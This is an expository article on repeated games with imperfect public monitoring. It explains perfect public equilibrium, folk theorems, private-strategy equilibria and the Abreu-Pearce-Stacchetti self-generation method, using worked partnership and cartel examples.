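# Perfect public equilibrium and the folk theorem in repeated games with product-structure monitoring

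## Repeated games in which players see only a noisy public outcome

A repeated game models a long-run relationship in which the same players face the same strategic situation every period and can base their choices on what happened before. A player who would cheat in a single encounter may hold back because cheating today can bring worse treatment tomorrow. In the simplest version of the theory, players see each other's past actions, so nobody can cheat unnoticed. In games with imperfect public monitoring, players instead see a common outcome, such as a price or the success of a project, that depends partly on their actions and partly on chance. They have to base rewards and punishments on that outcome.

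Cartels were one of the practical problems that led economists to this model. Firms that agree to restrict output all gain from the higher price, but each would gain still more by secretly producing extra, a danger that George Stigler had called "secret price cutting". *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that see only the market price, which also moves with random shifts in demand. The firms restrict output until the price drops below a trigger level, produce the larger quantities of ordinary one-period competition for a fixed number of periods, and then go back to restricting. No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, but weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger and starts a price war, even though every firm knows that nobody overproduced. The firms cannot agree to skip the price war because each would overproduce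 if a low price had no consequences.

*An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) studies two partners who cannot observe each other's effort. Their project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts (up to one), and they share the proceeds equally. If it fails, someone may have slacked, or both may have been unlucky. Repeating the game helps only to a limited extent. When the parameter measuring the disutility of effort is 2.8, each partner gets about 0.27 in the equilibrium of the one-shot game, while the best equal efforts would give each about 0.36. In the repeated game, no equilibrium gives the two partners more than 0.30 on average, however patient they are, so long as they discount the future at all.

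Patient players do better in repeated agency, where a principal pays an agent whose effort she cannot see, and can come close to efficiency. Radner and colleagues attribute the difference to how many players' actions are hidden. A player whom the others monitor imperfectly must be rewarded after good outcomes as well as punished after bad ones. If there is only one such player, the reward can come out of the other's payoff. When two partners must both be rewarded after the same success, neither reward can come out of the other partner's payoff, so the target payoffs must lie some way inside the feasible set to leave room for both. This explanation is informal, and making it exact requires a model that covers all three problems.

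### The stage game

The players repeat a one-period game called the stage game. It has players i = 1, …, N, each with a finite set of actions A_i. An action profile a lists one action for each player, and u_i(a) is player i's expected payoff when they play a. Players may also randomise, independently of one another. A mixed action α_i is a probability distribution over A_i. In a static Nash equilibrium, no player can raise her expected payoff by changing her action, pure or mixed, while the others keep theirs.

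The running example is a small partnership game from Wolitzky's (2024) lecture slides, *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*. Each of two players either exerts effort (E) or shirks (S). Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: effort | Player 2: shirk |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: effort** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player 1: shirk** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

ES denotes the profile in which player 1 works and player 2 shirks, and the other profiles are labeled the same way. Whatever her partner does, a player's effort lowers her own expected payoff by 1 and raises her partner's by 3. SS is therefore the only static Nash equilibrium, even with mixed actions. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because SS gives payoffs of (0,0), although both players would prefer the (2,2) from EE.

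### Payoffs over time

The players repeat the stage game without end. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on next period relative to this one, so a δ near 1 describes patient players. If they play a¹ in the first period, a² in the second and so on, player i's payoff in the repeated game is the expected value of

(1 − δ) [u_i(a¹) + δ u_i(a²) + δ² u_i(a³) + …].

The factor (1 − δ) turns the discounted sum into an average. A player who gets 2 in every period has a repeated-game payoff of 2, whatever δ is, so one can compare payoffs in the repeated game directly with those in the table.

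It also shows how little a single period affects the average payoff. With δ = 0.9, shirking once against a partner who works adds 1 to today's payoff and 0.1 to the average. If the partner could see the shirk and both then shirked for ever, the loss of 2 in each later period would take 1.8 off the average, far more than the shirk added. The payoffs available tomorrow are the same whatever happens today, so today's action matters later only because the players base their later actions on the past.

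### Who sees what

At the end of each period, an outcome, or signal, y from a finite set Y occurs with probability π(y|a), where a is the action profile the players chose. Monitoring is perfect if the signal reveals the action profile. It is public if all players see the same signal, which may be noisy. Each player then knows the past signals and her own past actions, but does not observe the other players' actions. Under private monitoring, players may receive different signals.

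Wolitzky illustrates the difference between public and private monitoring with two oligopolies. In Green and Porter's, firms choose quantities and all see the same market price. In Stigler's, firms choose prices and each sees only its own sales, so a firm with a bad month cannot tell whether its rivals had one too. Public monitoring gives players a common record, which Green and Porter's cartel members need so that they all know at the same time whether the industry is restricting output or in a price war.

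The partnership game has two versions, which differ only in their signals. Version A has a single signal for the partnership, which is good with probability 0.9 if both players work, 0.5 if exactly one shirks, and 0.1 if both shirk, and is otherwise bad. (Wolitzky's set-up allows any value between 0 and 0.5 for the last probability; with 0.1, each player's effort adds exactly 0.4 to the chance of a good signal.) Version B has one signal about each player, and both players see both signals. A player's signal is good with probability 0.9 if she works and 0.5 if she shirks, whatever her partner does, and the two signals are independent given the actions. Version B is the simplest case of a product structure.

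| Profile | A: good | B: both good | B: only 1's good | B: only 2's good | B: both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EE | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| ES | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| SE | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| SS | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Why a player cannot read her partner's action off her own payoff

This description appears to have a gap, because people usually notice their own payoffs. If a player who worked received a payoff of −1, she would know for certain that her partner had shirked, and the noisy signal would be irrelevant.

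The way out is to treat u_i(a) as an average. What player i actually receives is a realised payoff r_i(a_i, y), which depends only on her own action and the public outcome, and u_i(a) is its expectation:

u_i(a) = Σ_y π(y|a) r_i(a_i, y).

Each player's payoff depends only on her own action a_i and the public outcome y. She already knows both, so she learns nothing more from her payoff. Wolitzky calls this assumption observed own payoffs. It fits the problems that prompted the model. A cartel member's profit depends on its own output and the market price. *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting* (Radner 1986) defines a partnership partly by the condition that the others' actions affect a player only through a consequence everyone observes.

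Both versions of the example satisfy this condition. In version A, suppose each player receives 6.75 after a good signal and −0.75 after a bad one, minus 4 if she works. If both work, each expects 0.9 × 6.75 − 0.1 × 0.75 − 4 = 2. If one shirks, each receives 3 on average from the signal, so the shirker expects 3 and the worker expects 3 − 4 = −1. If both shirk, each expects 0.1 × 6.75 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 0. These values match all four cells of the payoff table. In version B, suppose each player receives 3.75 if her partner's signal is good and −3.75 if it is bad, minus 1 if she works. A partner who works then adds 0.9 × 3.75 − 0.1 × 3.75 = 3 to her expected payoff and a partner who shirks adds 0, which again reproduces the table.

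Realised payoffs of this sort do not always exist. If the signals had the same distribution whether or not the partner worked, no payoff based on one's own action and the signal could average 2 in one case and −1 in the other. Wolitzky notes that such payoffs do exist under a full rank condition on the signal distribution, which roughly means that different actions produce distinguishable distributions of signals. He also warns that comparisons of better and worse monitoring usually hold the expected payoffs u_i(a) fixed while π changes, so the realised payoffs have to change along with π. For example, the two versions of the partnership have identical payoff tables, but the cost of effort is 4 in one and 1 in the other.

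### Feasible payoffs and the Pareto frontier

A payoff vector is feasible if it is a weighted average of the stage-game payoff vectors u(a) = (u_1(a), …, u_N(a)), with non-negative weights that sum to one. The set of all feasible vectors, V, is the convex hull of the vectors u(a).

For the partnership, V is a rhombus with corners at (0,0), (3,−1), (2,2) and (−1,3), where player 1's payoff is listed first. Its Pareto frontier, the set of feasible vectors at which no player can gain without another losing, consists of the two edges that join (2,2) to (−1,3) and (3,−1). The total payoff is largest at (2,2), where it is 4. Moving away from (2,2) along either edge, one player loses 3 for every 1 that the other gains, so the total falls to 2 at the far end.

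Some feasible payoff vectors require coordination that players cannot achieve by randomising independently. For example, two friends each pick one of two restaurants. They get (2,1) if both choose the first, (1,2) if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. The vector (1.5, 1.5) is feasible because it is the average of (2,1) and (1,2), but friends who toss separate coins will sometimes choose differently and average less. They need a coin that both can see, which is the role of a public randomisation device. This is a random draw, independent of the players' past actions, that they all observe at the start of a period before they act.

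In the partnership game, independent mixing reaches every point of V because each player's effort has the same effects on payoffs whatever the other does. A public draw is still useful there because it lets the players respond to a bad signal by switching to SS together with some probability, say one in four, when always switching would be needlessly harsh. More generally, a public draw makes the set of equilibrium payoffs convex, and *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) adopts it as a very common assumption that can replace complicated sequences of pure actions with simpler strategies. Patient players can often do without a public draw by taking turns. If they alternate between SE and ES, beginning with SE, their average payoffs are about 1.11 and 0.89 at δ = 0.9, and both approach 1, the payoff from a fair public coin, as δ rises towards 1.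 According to Wolitzky, the set of equilibrium payoffs he studies is the same with or without a public draw in the limit of very patient players.

### What a folk theorem claims

Under a folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can obtain in equilibrium essentially any feasible payoff vector that gives each player more than her minimax payoff. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. In the partnership it is 0, because a player can always expect at least 0 by shirking. The name dates from the 1950s, when game theorists knew the original result well but nobody had published it.

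The standard folk theorem with discounting for games in which players observe actions comes from Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. It covers every two-player game, and games with more players if V has full dimension, meaning that it has as many dimensions as there are players. Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, explains that without this condition players may have no incentive to punish a deviator. Punishing may hurt the punishers, and nothing can make it worthwhile for them if they always receive the same payoffs as the deviator.

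A folk theorem establishes which payoffs are possible in equilibrium but does not predict which equilibrium the players will choose. In the partnership game, for example, shirking for ever remains an equilibrium at every discount factor. The theorem for observed actions does not automatically extend to noisy outcomes, as the partnership example of Radner, Myerson and Maskin had already shown. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) gives conditions under which it does, with applications to agency, partnerships, oligopoly and mechanism design. The central condition requires action profiles from which, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same distribution of public outcomes as a deviation by the other.

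At EE, version A of the partnership fails this test. If either player shirks, the chance of a good signal falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so an observer could not tell which of them shirked from any amount of signal data. In version B, shirking by player 1 worsens only her own signal, so the two players' deviations change the distribution of signals in different ways. The players still cannot be sure after any one period that somebody shirked, since a working player gets a bad signal one time in ten. But they know whose signal was bad and can make that player's future payoff depend on it.

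## Perfect public equilibrium

Whether the partners in version B would reward and punish each other according to their signals depends on what each knows then. Each knows her own past actions but not her partner's. In a perfect public equilibrium (PPE), players ignore their own past actions and respond only to the signals they have all seen.

### Histories and strategies

At the start of period t, the players share a public history hᵗ = (y¹, …, yᵗ⁻¹) of past signals. Player i also has a private history of her own past actions. A strategy for player i assigns a mixed action to each pair of public and private histories. The strategy is public if the mixed action depends only on hᵗ, so that, given the same past signals, she plays the same mixed action whatever her own past actions were. If the players have a public randomisation device, the public history also includes its draws.

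In version A, a player enters period three with one of four public histories and one of four private ones. A general strategy therefore specifies sixteen mixed actions for that period, while a public strategy specifies only four.

A strategy profile is a perfect public equilibrium (PPE) if every player's strategy is public and if, after every public history, the strategies from then on form a Nash equilibrium. E(δ) is the set of PPE payoff vectors when the players' discount factor is δ.

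When players observe one another's actions, game theorists usually require equilibria to be subgame-perfect. A subgame is a part of the game that begins at a point where all players know everything that has happened so far, and a subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. This requirement rules out threats that nobody would want to carry out. But in the partnership, neither partner ever learns for certain what the other did in the first period, so the only subgame is the whole game and every Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect.

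*An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) explains that public strategies restore the public history as a point from which to check players' incentives. If nobody's future play depends on hidden past actions, the public history is enough to work out what every player will do next and whether anyone could do better. Under perfect monitoring, the public history lists all past actions, so perfect public equilibrium is the same as subgame-perfect equilibrium.

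### Simple equilibria and public best replies

Playing a static Nash equilibrium in every period, whatever the signals, is a PPE. The strategies are public, and today's action has no effect on anyone's future play, so each player does best by maximising today's payoff, which her equilibrium action already does. Every finite stage game has a static Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed actions, so a PPE exists at every discount factor.

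This equilibrium can also serve as a punishment. In version A, suppose both partners play grim trigger, working until the first bad signal and shirking forever afterwards. After a bad signal, they repeat the static equilibrium SS, so neither gains by working alone. Before that, the payoff v from working satisfies v = (1 − δ)2 + δ(0.9)v, which gives about 1.05 at δ = 0.9. Shirking once would give 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.05, or about 0.77, so both prefer to work. As Wolitzky points out, the grim-trigger payoff falls towards 0 as the partners become more patient and δ approaches 1, because a bad signal eventually ends cooperation for good.

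These checks considered only deviations that begin after a public history. A player might also try something more elaborate that depends on her own past actions, but against public strategies she cannot gain from it. Let W_i(hᵗ) be the highest average payoff player i can get from period t on, when the others use public strategies σ₋ᵢ. It satisfies

W_i(hᵗ) = max over a_i of { (1 − δ) u_i(a_i, σ₋ᵢ(hᵗ)) + δ Σ_y π(y | a_i, σ₋ᵢ(hᵗ)) W_i(hᵗ, y) }.

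Player i's own past actions do not appear in this equation. An action that attains the maximum after hᵗ is therefore optimal whatever she did before, and choosing one such action for each public history gives her a public best reply. Suppose a partner shirked yesterday but the signal was good. Only she knows that she shirked, but her best action today is the same as if she had worked. A PPE therefore remains an equilibrium when players can use any strategy.

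### Pure strategies lose nothing

The standard solution concept for games with hidden actions is sequential equilibrium. Each player must act optimally given her own information and her beliefs about what the others have done. After events that should never happen in equilibrium, those beliefs must be the limit of beliefs that would be correct if players made increasingly rare mistakes. Sequential equilibrium allows private strategies, which depend on a player's own past actions as well as the signals.

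If players do not randomise and every signal can occur after every action profile, private strategies add no new outcomes. *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi, 2001) proves this for a game played twice. Let σ_i(a_i, y) be player i's second-period action after she chooses a_i and sees signal y. If her strategy is to choose a_i* in the first period, we can replace σ_i(a_i, y) with σ_i(a_i*, y), so that she behaves as if she had chosen a_i* even when she did not.

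Nothing changes if she follows the plan. If she deviated in the first period, she still believes that the others chose their planned actions, since no signal could contradict this. She therefore expects them to continue as planned after y. The action σ_i(a_i*, y) is a best reply to that continuation when she has followed the plan, so it is also a best reply after she deviates. Making the same replacement for each player gives a PPE with the same outcomes. With more than two periods, the argument applies period by period.

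Mailath and colleagues show that the condition on signals matters, using a counterexample with three players who each choose c or d and learn only how many of them chose c. All three are supposed to choose c at first. If player 3 secretly chooses d, the count is two, which would not happen if everyone followed their strategies, and players 1 and 2 may each believe that the other deviated. Under their strategies, a player who chose d chooses c next, so each expects c from the other and responds with d. This hurts player 3 enough to deter him, although neither of the others knows that he deviated. No PPE could punish him this severely, because after any signal the last-period actions would have to form a static Nash equilibrium.

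### How remembering one's own action can help

When players randomise, their own past actions can become useful information. If two players have both mixed, each may be able to infer something about the other's action from the public signal and her own action, and both may want to act on what they infer.

The gain is easy to calculate in another example from Mailath and colleagues. Two players each pick 1, 2 or 3. If the numbers match, both get 0. Otherwise the player whose number is one step ahead gets 2 and the other gets 1, counting 1 as the step after 3. In the only static Nash equilibrium, both players pick each number with probability one third, and each gets 1 on average.

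The players play the game twice. In between, they see one of three public messages: "the numbers differed", "player 1 was not one step ahead" or "player 2 was not one step ahead". Whatever the players chose, exactly two of these messages are true, and a fair draw selects which of the two they see.

Suppose they randomise evenly in the first period and the message is that the numbers differed. Each then repeats her number. A player who picked 1 knows that the other picked 2 or 3 with equal probability and will repeat it. Repeating 1 gives her 1.5 on average, more than either alternative. After the other two messages, one player moves up a step and the other moves down, which again guarantees different numbers. Each player therefore expects 1.5 in the second period whatever she picked in the first, so she is willing to randomise her first pick.

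A PPE cannot achieve this because, after any message, public strategies must give a static Nash equilibrium in the last period, and the only one gives each player a payoff of 1. Observing the actions would not help either, since the players would again have to play the static equilibrium in both periods. They do better with the less informative signal because the remaining uncertainty lets them coordinate without either knowing exactly what the other will do.

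The gain depends on players randomising separately in each period. *Equivalence of public mixed-strategies and private behavior strategies* (2002) shows that players lose nothing by being restricted to public strategies if they can instead draw a complete public plan at random before play starts. A player who remembers which plan she drew can work out from the signals what she did in each period. But her partner does not know which plan she drew, so such an equilibrium need not be a PPE.

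### Private strategies that beat every PPE

Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, showed that private strategies can improve efficiency in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In their equilibrium, each player's strategy has two states, and what is optimal for a player does not depend on the other's state, so she does not need to work out what the other player has privately observed.

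A third version of the partnership, version C, shows how such a strategy can work. The payoff table is unchanged, but the signal is now bad with probability 0.1 if both work, 0.2 if one shirks and 0.7 if both do. One conscientious partner can nearly carry the project alone. (Realised payoffs of 5 and −25 for a worker, and 4.2 and −1.8 for a shirker, after good and bad signals respectively, reproduce the table.)

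When both partners are supposed to work, a bad signal is poor evidence of shirking, because one partner's shirking raises the probability of a bad signal only from 0.1 to 0.2. But if a player has shirked herself, her partner's shirking raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.7. She can therefore test her partner more accurately by shirking occasionally, provided she remembers when she shirked.

With δ = 0.99, let each player follow these rules:

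- In the cooperative state, work with probability 0.95 and shirk with probability 0.05. After shirking and seeing a bad signal, move to the punishing state with probability 0.475. Otherwise stay.
- In the punishing state, shirk. After a good signal, return to the cooperative state with probability 0.024. Otherwise stay.

A player's average payoff is 1.45 if her partner is in the cooperative state and 0.6 if her partner is in the punishing state. Against a cooperative partner, shirking adds 1 to today's payoff, or 0.01 to the average. It also raises the probability that the partner starts punishing by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.475, or about 0.012. Punishment lowers her average payoff by 0.85 from next period on, so the expected loss is also 0.01. Against a punishing partner, working lowers her average payoff by 0.01 but raises the chance of forgiveness by just enough to make up for it. Working and shirking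 are equally good in both cases, so following the rules is optimal whatever a player believes about her partner's state. If both players start in the cooperative state, each gets 1.45.

No PPE of version C gives the partners a total of more than 2, however patient they are. To make both work, both partners' future payoffs must fall after a bad signal. As in the partnership of Radner, Myerson and Maskin, neither can receive what the other loses. One partner's shirking raises the chance of a bad signal by only 0.1, so to offset the one-period gain of 1 from shirking, each must lose at least 10 when the signal occurs. It occurs with probability 0.1 even when both work, so each has an expected loss of at least 1 per period and is left with at most 2 − 1 = 1.

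Mixing does not raise this limit. If the two probabilities of shirking add up to s and neither partner shirks for certain, the same calculation limits the total to 4 − 2s − 2(1 + s)/(1 + 2s), which reaches its maximum of 2 at s = 0. If one partner shirks for certain, the stage game gives a total of at most 2. The private strategies give a total of 2.9. Under them, each partner loses 0.15 to the other's occasional shirking and 0.4 to punishments, compared with a loss of 1 under public strategies.

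In *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, Obara (2000) had already found a similar equilibrium in a partnership with two public signals. In one of his examples, private strategies come close to full efficiency, although PPE payoffs do not. An earlier version of Kandori and Obara's paper also reports gains from private strategies in games with many signals. The folk theorem already holds for PPE in those games, so the gains are in the payoffs players can obtain at a given δ below one.

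These equilibria may be fragile, because players have to randomise in exact proportions even though they are always indifferent. Wolitzky (2024, *Lecture 8*) raises this problem for the wider class of equilibria in which beliefs about the other player's history do not matter. He asks why an otherwise indifferent player would not follow her taste if players' tastes varied slightly from period to period. He describes the question as subtle and not fully understood.

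### Why theorists still use PPE

Restricting attention to PPE makes the analysis much easier. After any public history, the rest of a PPE is itself a PPE of the same repeated game, so the vector of future payoffs again belongs to E(δ). One can therefore analyse a single period together with promised payoffs from that set, which is the idea behind self-generation. One could object that the restriction is chosen for convenience, since players do remember their own actions, and the partners in version C would lose nearly a third of their payoff by ignoring them.

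Private strategies do not allow this, because the public history alone does not determine the players' expected payoffs. Two players who have seen the same signals may expect different things from each other, so one would have to track each player's beliefs about the other's past actions and about the other's beliefs. Mailath and Morris (2006) defend PPE as the natural way to require rational behaviour after every history when strategies are public, and as "relatively easy to check".

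A folk theorem for PPE still holds when players can use private strategies, because every PPE payoff remains an equilibrium payoff. An upper limit on PPE payoffs may not hold, since private strategies can yield higher payoffs, as they do in version C. This problem does not arise under a product structure, because once the players have seen the signals, a player learns nothing more about what her partner did from her own past action.

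## Enforceability and self-generation

In a PPE, the continuation payoff vector after each signal is in E(δ). Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, used this fact to develop a method for finding E(δ), generalising a technique from their earlier work on cartels. Searching through strategies is impractical because each one has to specify an action after infinitely many histories, so they asked which payoffs players can reach by playing a single period and then receiving payoffs from a given set. Their analysis covered pure strategies, and Sugaya and Wolitzky credit Fudenberg and colleagues with extending it to mixed ones.

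Levin's *Repeated Games II* (2006) compares the problem to that of a principal who motivates an agent by promising payments that depend on results. In a repeated game, higher or lower future payoffs take the place of these payments. No court enforces the promises, so players can only promise payoffs that some equilibrium would deliver.

### Paying for today's actions with tomorrow's payoffs

Let W be a set of payoff vectors. The continuation payoff w(y), a vector in W, lists what each player gets on average from next period on if today's signal is y. These continuation payoffs enforce a mixed profile α if, for every player i, each action that α_i uses with positive probability maximises

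(1 − δ) u_i(a_i, α₋ᵢ) + δ Σ_y π(y | a_i, α₋ᵢ) w_i(y)

over all her actions a_i. In other words, α is a static Nash equilibrium of the one-period game once the players count the continuation payoffs. The profile is enforceable on W if some choice of continuation payoffs from W enforces it.

Today's play and the continuation payoffs together give the players

v = (1 − δ) u(α) + δ Σ_y π(y | α) w(y).

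Economists call this condition promise keeping. If the players were expecting v, today's payoffs and the payoffs promised from tomorrow on must average to v. A vector v is decomposable on W if some α and w satisfy both conditions, and B(δ, W) is the set of all vectors decomposable on W.

In version B of the partnership, suppose both players are supposed to work, and player 1's continuation payoff is higher by D after her own signal is good than after it is bad. If she shirks, she gains 1 today, which adds 1 − δ to her average payoff. Her chance of a good signal falls from p = 0.9 to q = 0.5, which costs her δ(p − q)D. She is willing to work if

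D ≥ (1 − δ) / (δ(p − q)) = 2.5(1 − δ)/δ.

The required difference is about 0.28 at δ = 0.9 and 0.025 at δ = 0.99. More patient players need smaller differences because they give less weight to a single period's gain.

Promise keeping then fixes the average continuation payoff. To give each player 1.5 at δ = 0.9, this average must be (1.5 − 0.1 × 2)/0.9, or about 1.44. A player can get 1.47 after a good signal and 1.19 after a bad one. She then expects 1.5 whether she works or shirks, so she is willing to work. The four possible continuation vectors, one for each pair of signals, all lie in V, so (1.5, 1.5) belongs to B(0.9, V). This does not yet make it an equilibrium payoff, because the players also need a way to deliver (1.19, 1.19) if both signals are bad, and then a way to deliver whatever they promise in that period.

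### Sets that generate themselves

A set W is self-generating if W ⊂ B(δ, W), meaning that the players can achieve every payoff vector in W by choosing actions today and promising payoff vectors from W for tomorrow. Each promised vector is also in W, so the players can keep the promise by making further promises from W.

When δ = 5/6, Version B has a self-generating set with only four vectors: (1.75, 1.75), (1.75, 1.25), (1.25, 1.75) and (1.25, 1.25). These are the payoffs when each player works if her partner's last signal was good and shirks if it was bad. A player's average payoff is 1.75 when her partner is about to work and 1.25 when her partner is about to shirk. The difference of 0.5 is exactly what the formula requires at this δ, so she is always indifferent between working and shirking.

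To deliver (1.75, 1.25), for example, player 1 shirks and player 2 works. Player 1 gets 3 today and has a good signal with probability 0.5, so her average payoff is 3/6 + (5/6)(0.5 × 1.75 + 0.5 × 1.25) = 1.75. Player 2 gets −1 today but has a good signal with probability 0.9, so her average payoff is −1/6 + (5/6)(0.9 × 1.75 + 0.1 × 1.25) = 1.25.

If the players were more patient, the punishments under these rules would be too severe. A player would then want to work even when she was supposed to shirk, so the rules would no longer form an equilibrium. A public draw solves this by letting a player sometimes ignore her partner's bad signal. At δ = 0.9, she shirks after a bad signal with probability about 0.93. The two payoff levels are then 1.75 and 1.45, and the partner's expected payoff after a bad signal is 1.47, which is 0.28 less than after a good one.

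Levin finds a similar problem in a noisy prisoner's dilemma with one shared signal and no public draw. Both players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. These strategies form an equilibrium only for an intermediate range of δ, because impatient players would cheat after a good signal and very patient players would cooperate even after a bad signal.

With a public draw, players need only the extreme points of the convex set of continuation payoffs, because a lottery over extreme points can replace any other vector in the set without changing anyone's incentives. Abreu and colleagues call this the bang-bang property. Wolitzky notes that without a public draw, the property can fail when signals are discrete but still holds when signals and payoffs are continuous, because fine differences in the signal can replace the draw.

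### Why self-generation characterises equilibrium payoffs

The set of PPE payoffs is self-generating, meaning that E(δ) ⊂ B(δ, E(δ)). Take any v in E(δ) and a PPE that delivers it. Let α be the profile the players choose in the first period, and let w(y) be their expected payoffs from the second period on after signal y. Their strategies after y form a PPE, so w(y) belongs to E(δ). Together, α and w give v, so promise keeping holds. No player gains by changing her first-period action, so w enforces α. Hence v is in B(δ, E(δ)).

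Conversely, if W is bounded and self-generating, then B(δ, W) ⊂ E(δ), and since W ⊂ B(δ, W), also W ⊂ E(δ). This direction is more useful because we can prove that a payoff vector is an equilibrium payoff by finding a bounded self-generating set that contains it. The proof builds an equilibrium with payoff v for each v in B(δ, W).

1. *Build the strategies.* Some profile α¹ and continuation payoffs w¹(y) in W decompose v. The players choose α¹ in the first period. After signal y, they have to deliver w¹(y), which is in W and therefore in B(δ, W). Another profile and another set of continuation payoffs in W decompose it in turn. Repeating this step gives a mixed action for every player after every public history.

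2. *Check that the strategies deliver v.* Applying promise keeping T times shows that v equals the players' expected payoffs from the first T periods, with their usual weights, plus δᵀ times the expected promise for the periods after that. Because W is bounded, this last term goes to 0 as T grows. The actual payoffs from the strategies therefore add up to v. By the same argument, the players receive w(y) after any history that promises it.

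3. *Rule out deviations in a single period.* After every public history, the continuation payoffs enforce the planned profile. By step 2, these are the payoffs the players will actually receive. No player can gain by changing her action once and then returning to her strategy.

4. *Rule out longer deviations.* Suppose a more complicated deviation raised a player's average payoff by some ε > 0. What she does after period T changes her payoff by at most δᵀ times a constant, so for large T she would still gain at least ε/2 if she returned to her strategy after T periods. But in the last period in which she departs from her strategy, step 3 shows that she would do at least as well by following it. She can therefore drop that departure without loss. The same reasoning applies to the period before, and so on back to the first, until no departure is left. She could not have gained anything, which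 contradicts the assumption.

The strategies are public and form a Nash equilibrium after every public history, so they are a PPE with payoff v. Step 4 is the one-shot deviation principle, which Ali (2011) proves in *Notes for Economics 200c* for games with observed actions. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (2023) obtains a similar self-generation result for private monitoring by making continuation payoffs depend on messages the players send.

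### Why the set must be bounded

Without a bound on promised payoffs, players could appear to earn payoffs they never receive. Suppose the partners shirk in every period, so each always gets 0, but they claim that this is worth 1 to each of them. To justify the claim, they promise themselves 1/δ from tomorrow on, since (1 − δ) × 0 + δ × (1/δ) = 1. Tomorrow they shirk again and promise 1/δ² from the day after, and so on. These promises do not depend on the signals, so shirking is optimal in each period, and promise keeping always holds.

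The set of all vectors (c, c) with c ≥ 0 is self-generating because the players can justify each (c, c) by promising (c/δ, c/δ), yet it contains payoffs that no strategy can deliver. Step 2 of the proof fails for this set because, starting from c = 1, the promise after T periods is 1/δᵀ, and its discounted value is 1 however large T is. At δ = 0.9, the promise exceeds 3, the highest payoff in the table, after eleven periods.

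### The largest fixed point

All PPE payoffs are feasible, so the set of PPE payoffs, E(δ), is bounded. It is also self-generating, which means E(δ) ⊂ B(δ, E(δ)), and the second result gives the reverse inclusion, B(δ, E(δ)) ⊂ E(δ). Therefore E(δ) = B(δ, E(δ)), so E(δ) is a fixed point of B, and it contains every other bounded self-generating set.

It need not be the only fixed point. In the partnership game, the set containing only (0,0) is a fixed point for every δ, because continuation payoffs of (0,0) after every signal can enforce only SS, which gives (0,0) again.

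To find the largest fixed point, one can start with a set that is too large and remove what the players cannot deliver. If W is contained in W′, then B(δ, W) is contained in B(δ, W′), because having more continuation payoffs to choose from cannot rule anything out. Writing B(V) for B(δ, V), this gives a sequence of shrinking sets,

V ⊃ B(V) ⊃ B(B(V)) ⊃ …

The first inclusion holds because an average of feasible payoffs is feasible, and the others follow by applying B to both sides. Every set in the sequence contains E(δ), since V contains E(δ) and B leaves E(δ) unchanged.

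The intersection of all the sets in the sequence lies in E(δ) because it is bounded and self-generating. To show that it is self-generating, let v be any point in the intersection. For each k, some action profile and continuation payoffs from the k-th set decompose v. Mixed profiles and feasible continuation payoffs both come from closed, bounded sets, so some subsequence of these choices converges. Its limit still satisfies promise keeping and the incentive constraints, which are weak inequalities. The limiting continuation payoffs belong to every set in the sequence, because the sets are closed and each contains the next. The limit therefore decomposes v using continuation payoffs from the intersection.

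Version B with δ = 0.3 gives a simple example of the sequence. Deterring a shirk requires a continuation difference of about 5.8, but a player's feasible payoffs range only from −1 to 3, so continuation payoffs cannot induce either player to work, even with some probability. Both therefore shirk and get 0 today, and B(V) is V scaled by 0.3 around (0,0). The next set is V scaled by 0.09, and only (0,0) remains in the limit. At higher discount factors the sets can have many more corners, and finding the limit usually takes numerical methods such as the one in *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring*.

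### Which profiles players can enforce at all

At δ = 0.3, the players could not promise enough to make anyone work. Some profiles cannot be enforced by promises of any size, because the signals do not carry the necessary information. If continuation payoffs can be any real numbers, a profile α is enforceable exactly when no player has a mixed action that gives her a higher stage-game payoff without changing the distribution of outcomes.

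One direction is easy. If a player can change her action without changing the distribution of outcomes, her expected continuation payoff stays the same, whatever w is. If the change also raises her payoff today, no choice of w can deter it.

For the other direction, fix what the others do and let f(ρ) be the highest stage-game payoff player i can get from any mixed action that produces the outcome distribution ρ. The function f is concave, because she can always randomise between two mixed actions and average both their payoffs and their outcome distributions. Let ρ* be the distribution when she plays α_i. If she has no profitable deviation that leaves ρ* unchanged, her payoff from α_i is f(ρ*). A concave function lies below a flat surface that touches it at ρ*, so there are numbers c(y), one for each outcome, with

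f(ρ) ≤ f(ρ*) + Σ_y c(y) (ρ(y) − ρ*(y))

for every ρ she can produce. (The slopes are finite even at the edge of the range of ρ, because she has finitely many actions.) These numbers are the charges that will deter her. Set w_i(y) = −c(y)(1 − δ)/δ, plus a constant that makes promise keeping hold. Any deviation that raises her payoff today now changes the distribution of outcomes in a way that costs her at least as much tomorrow.

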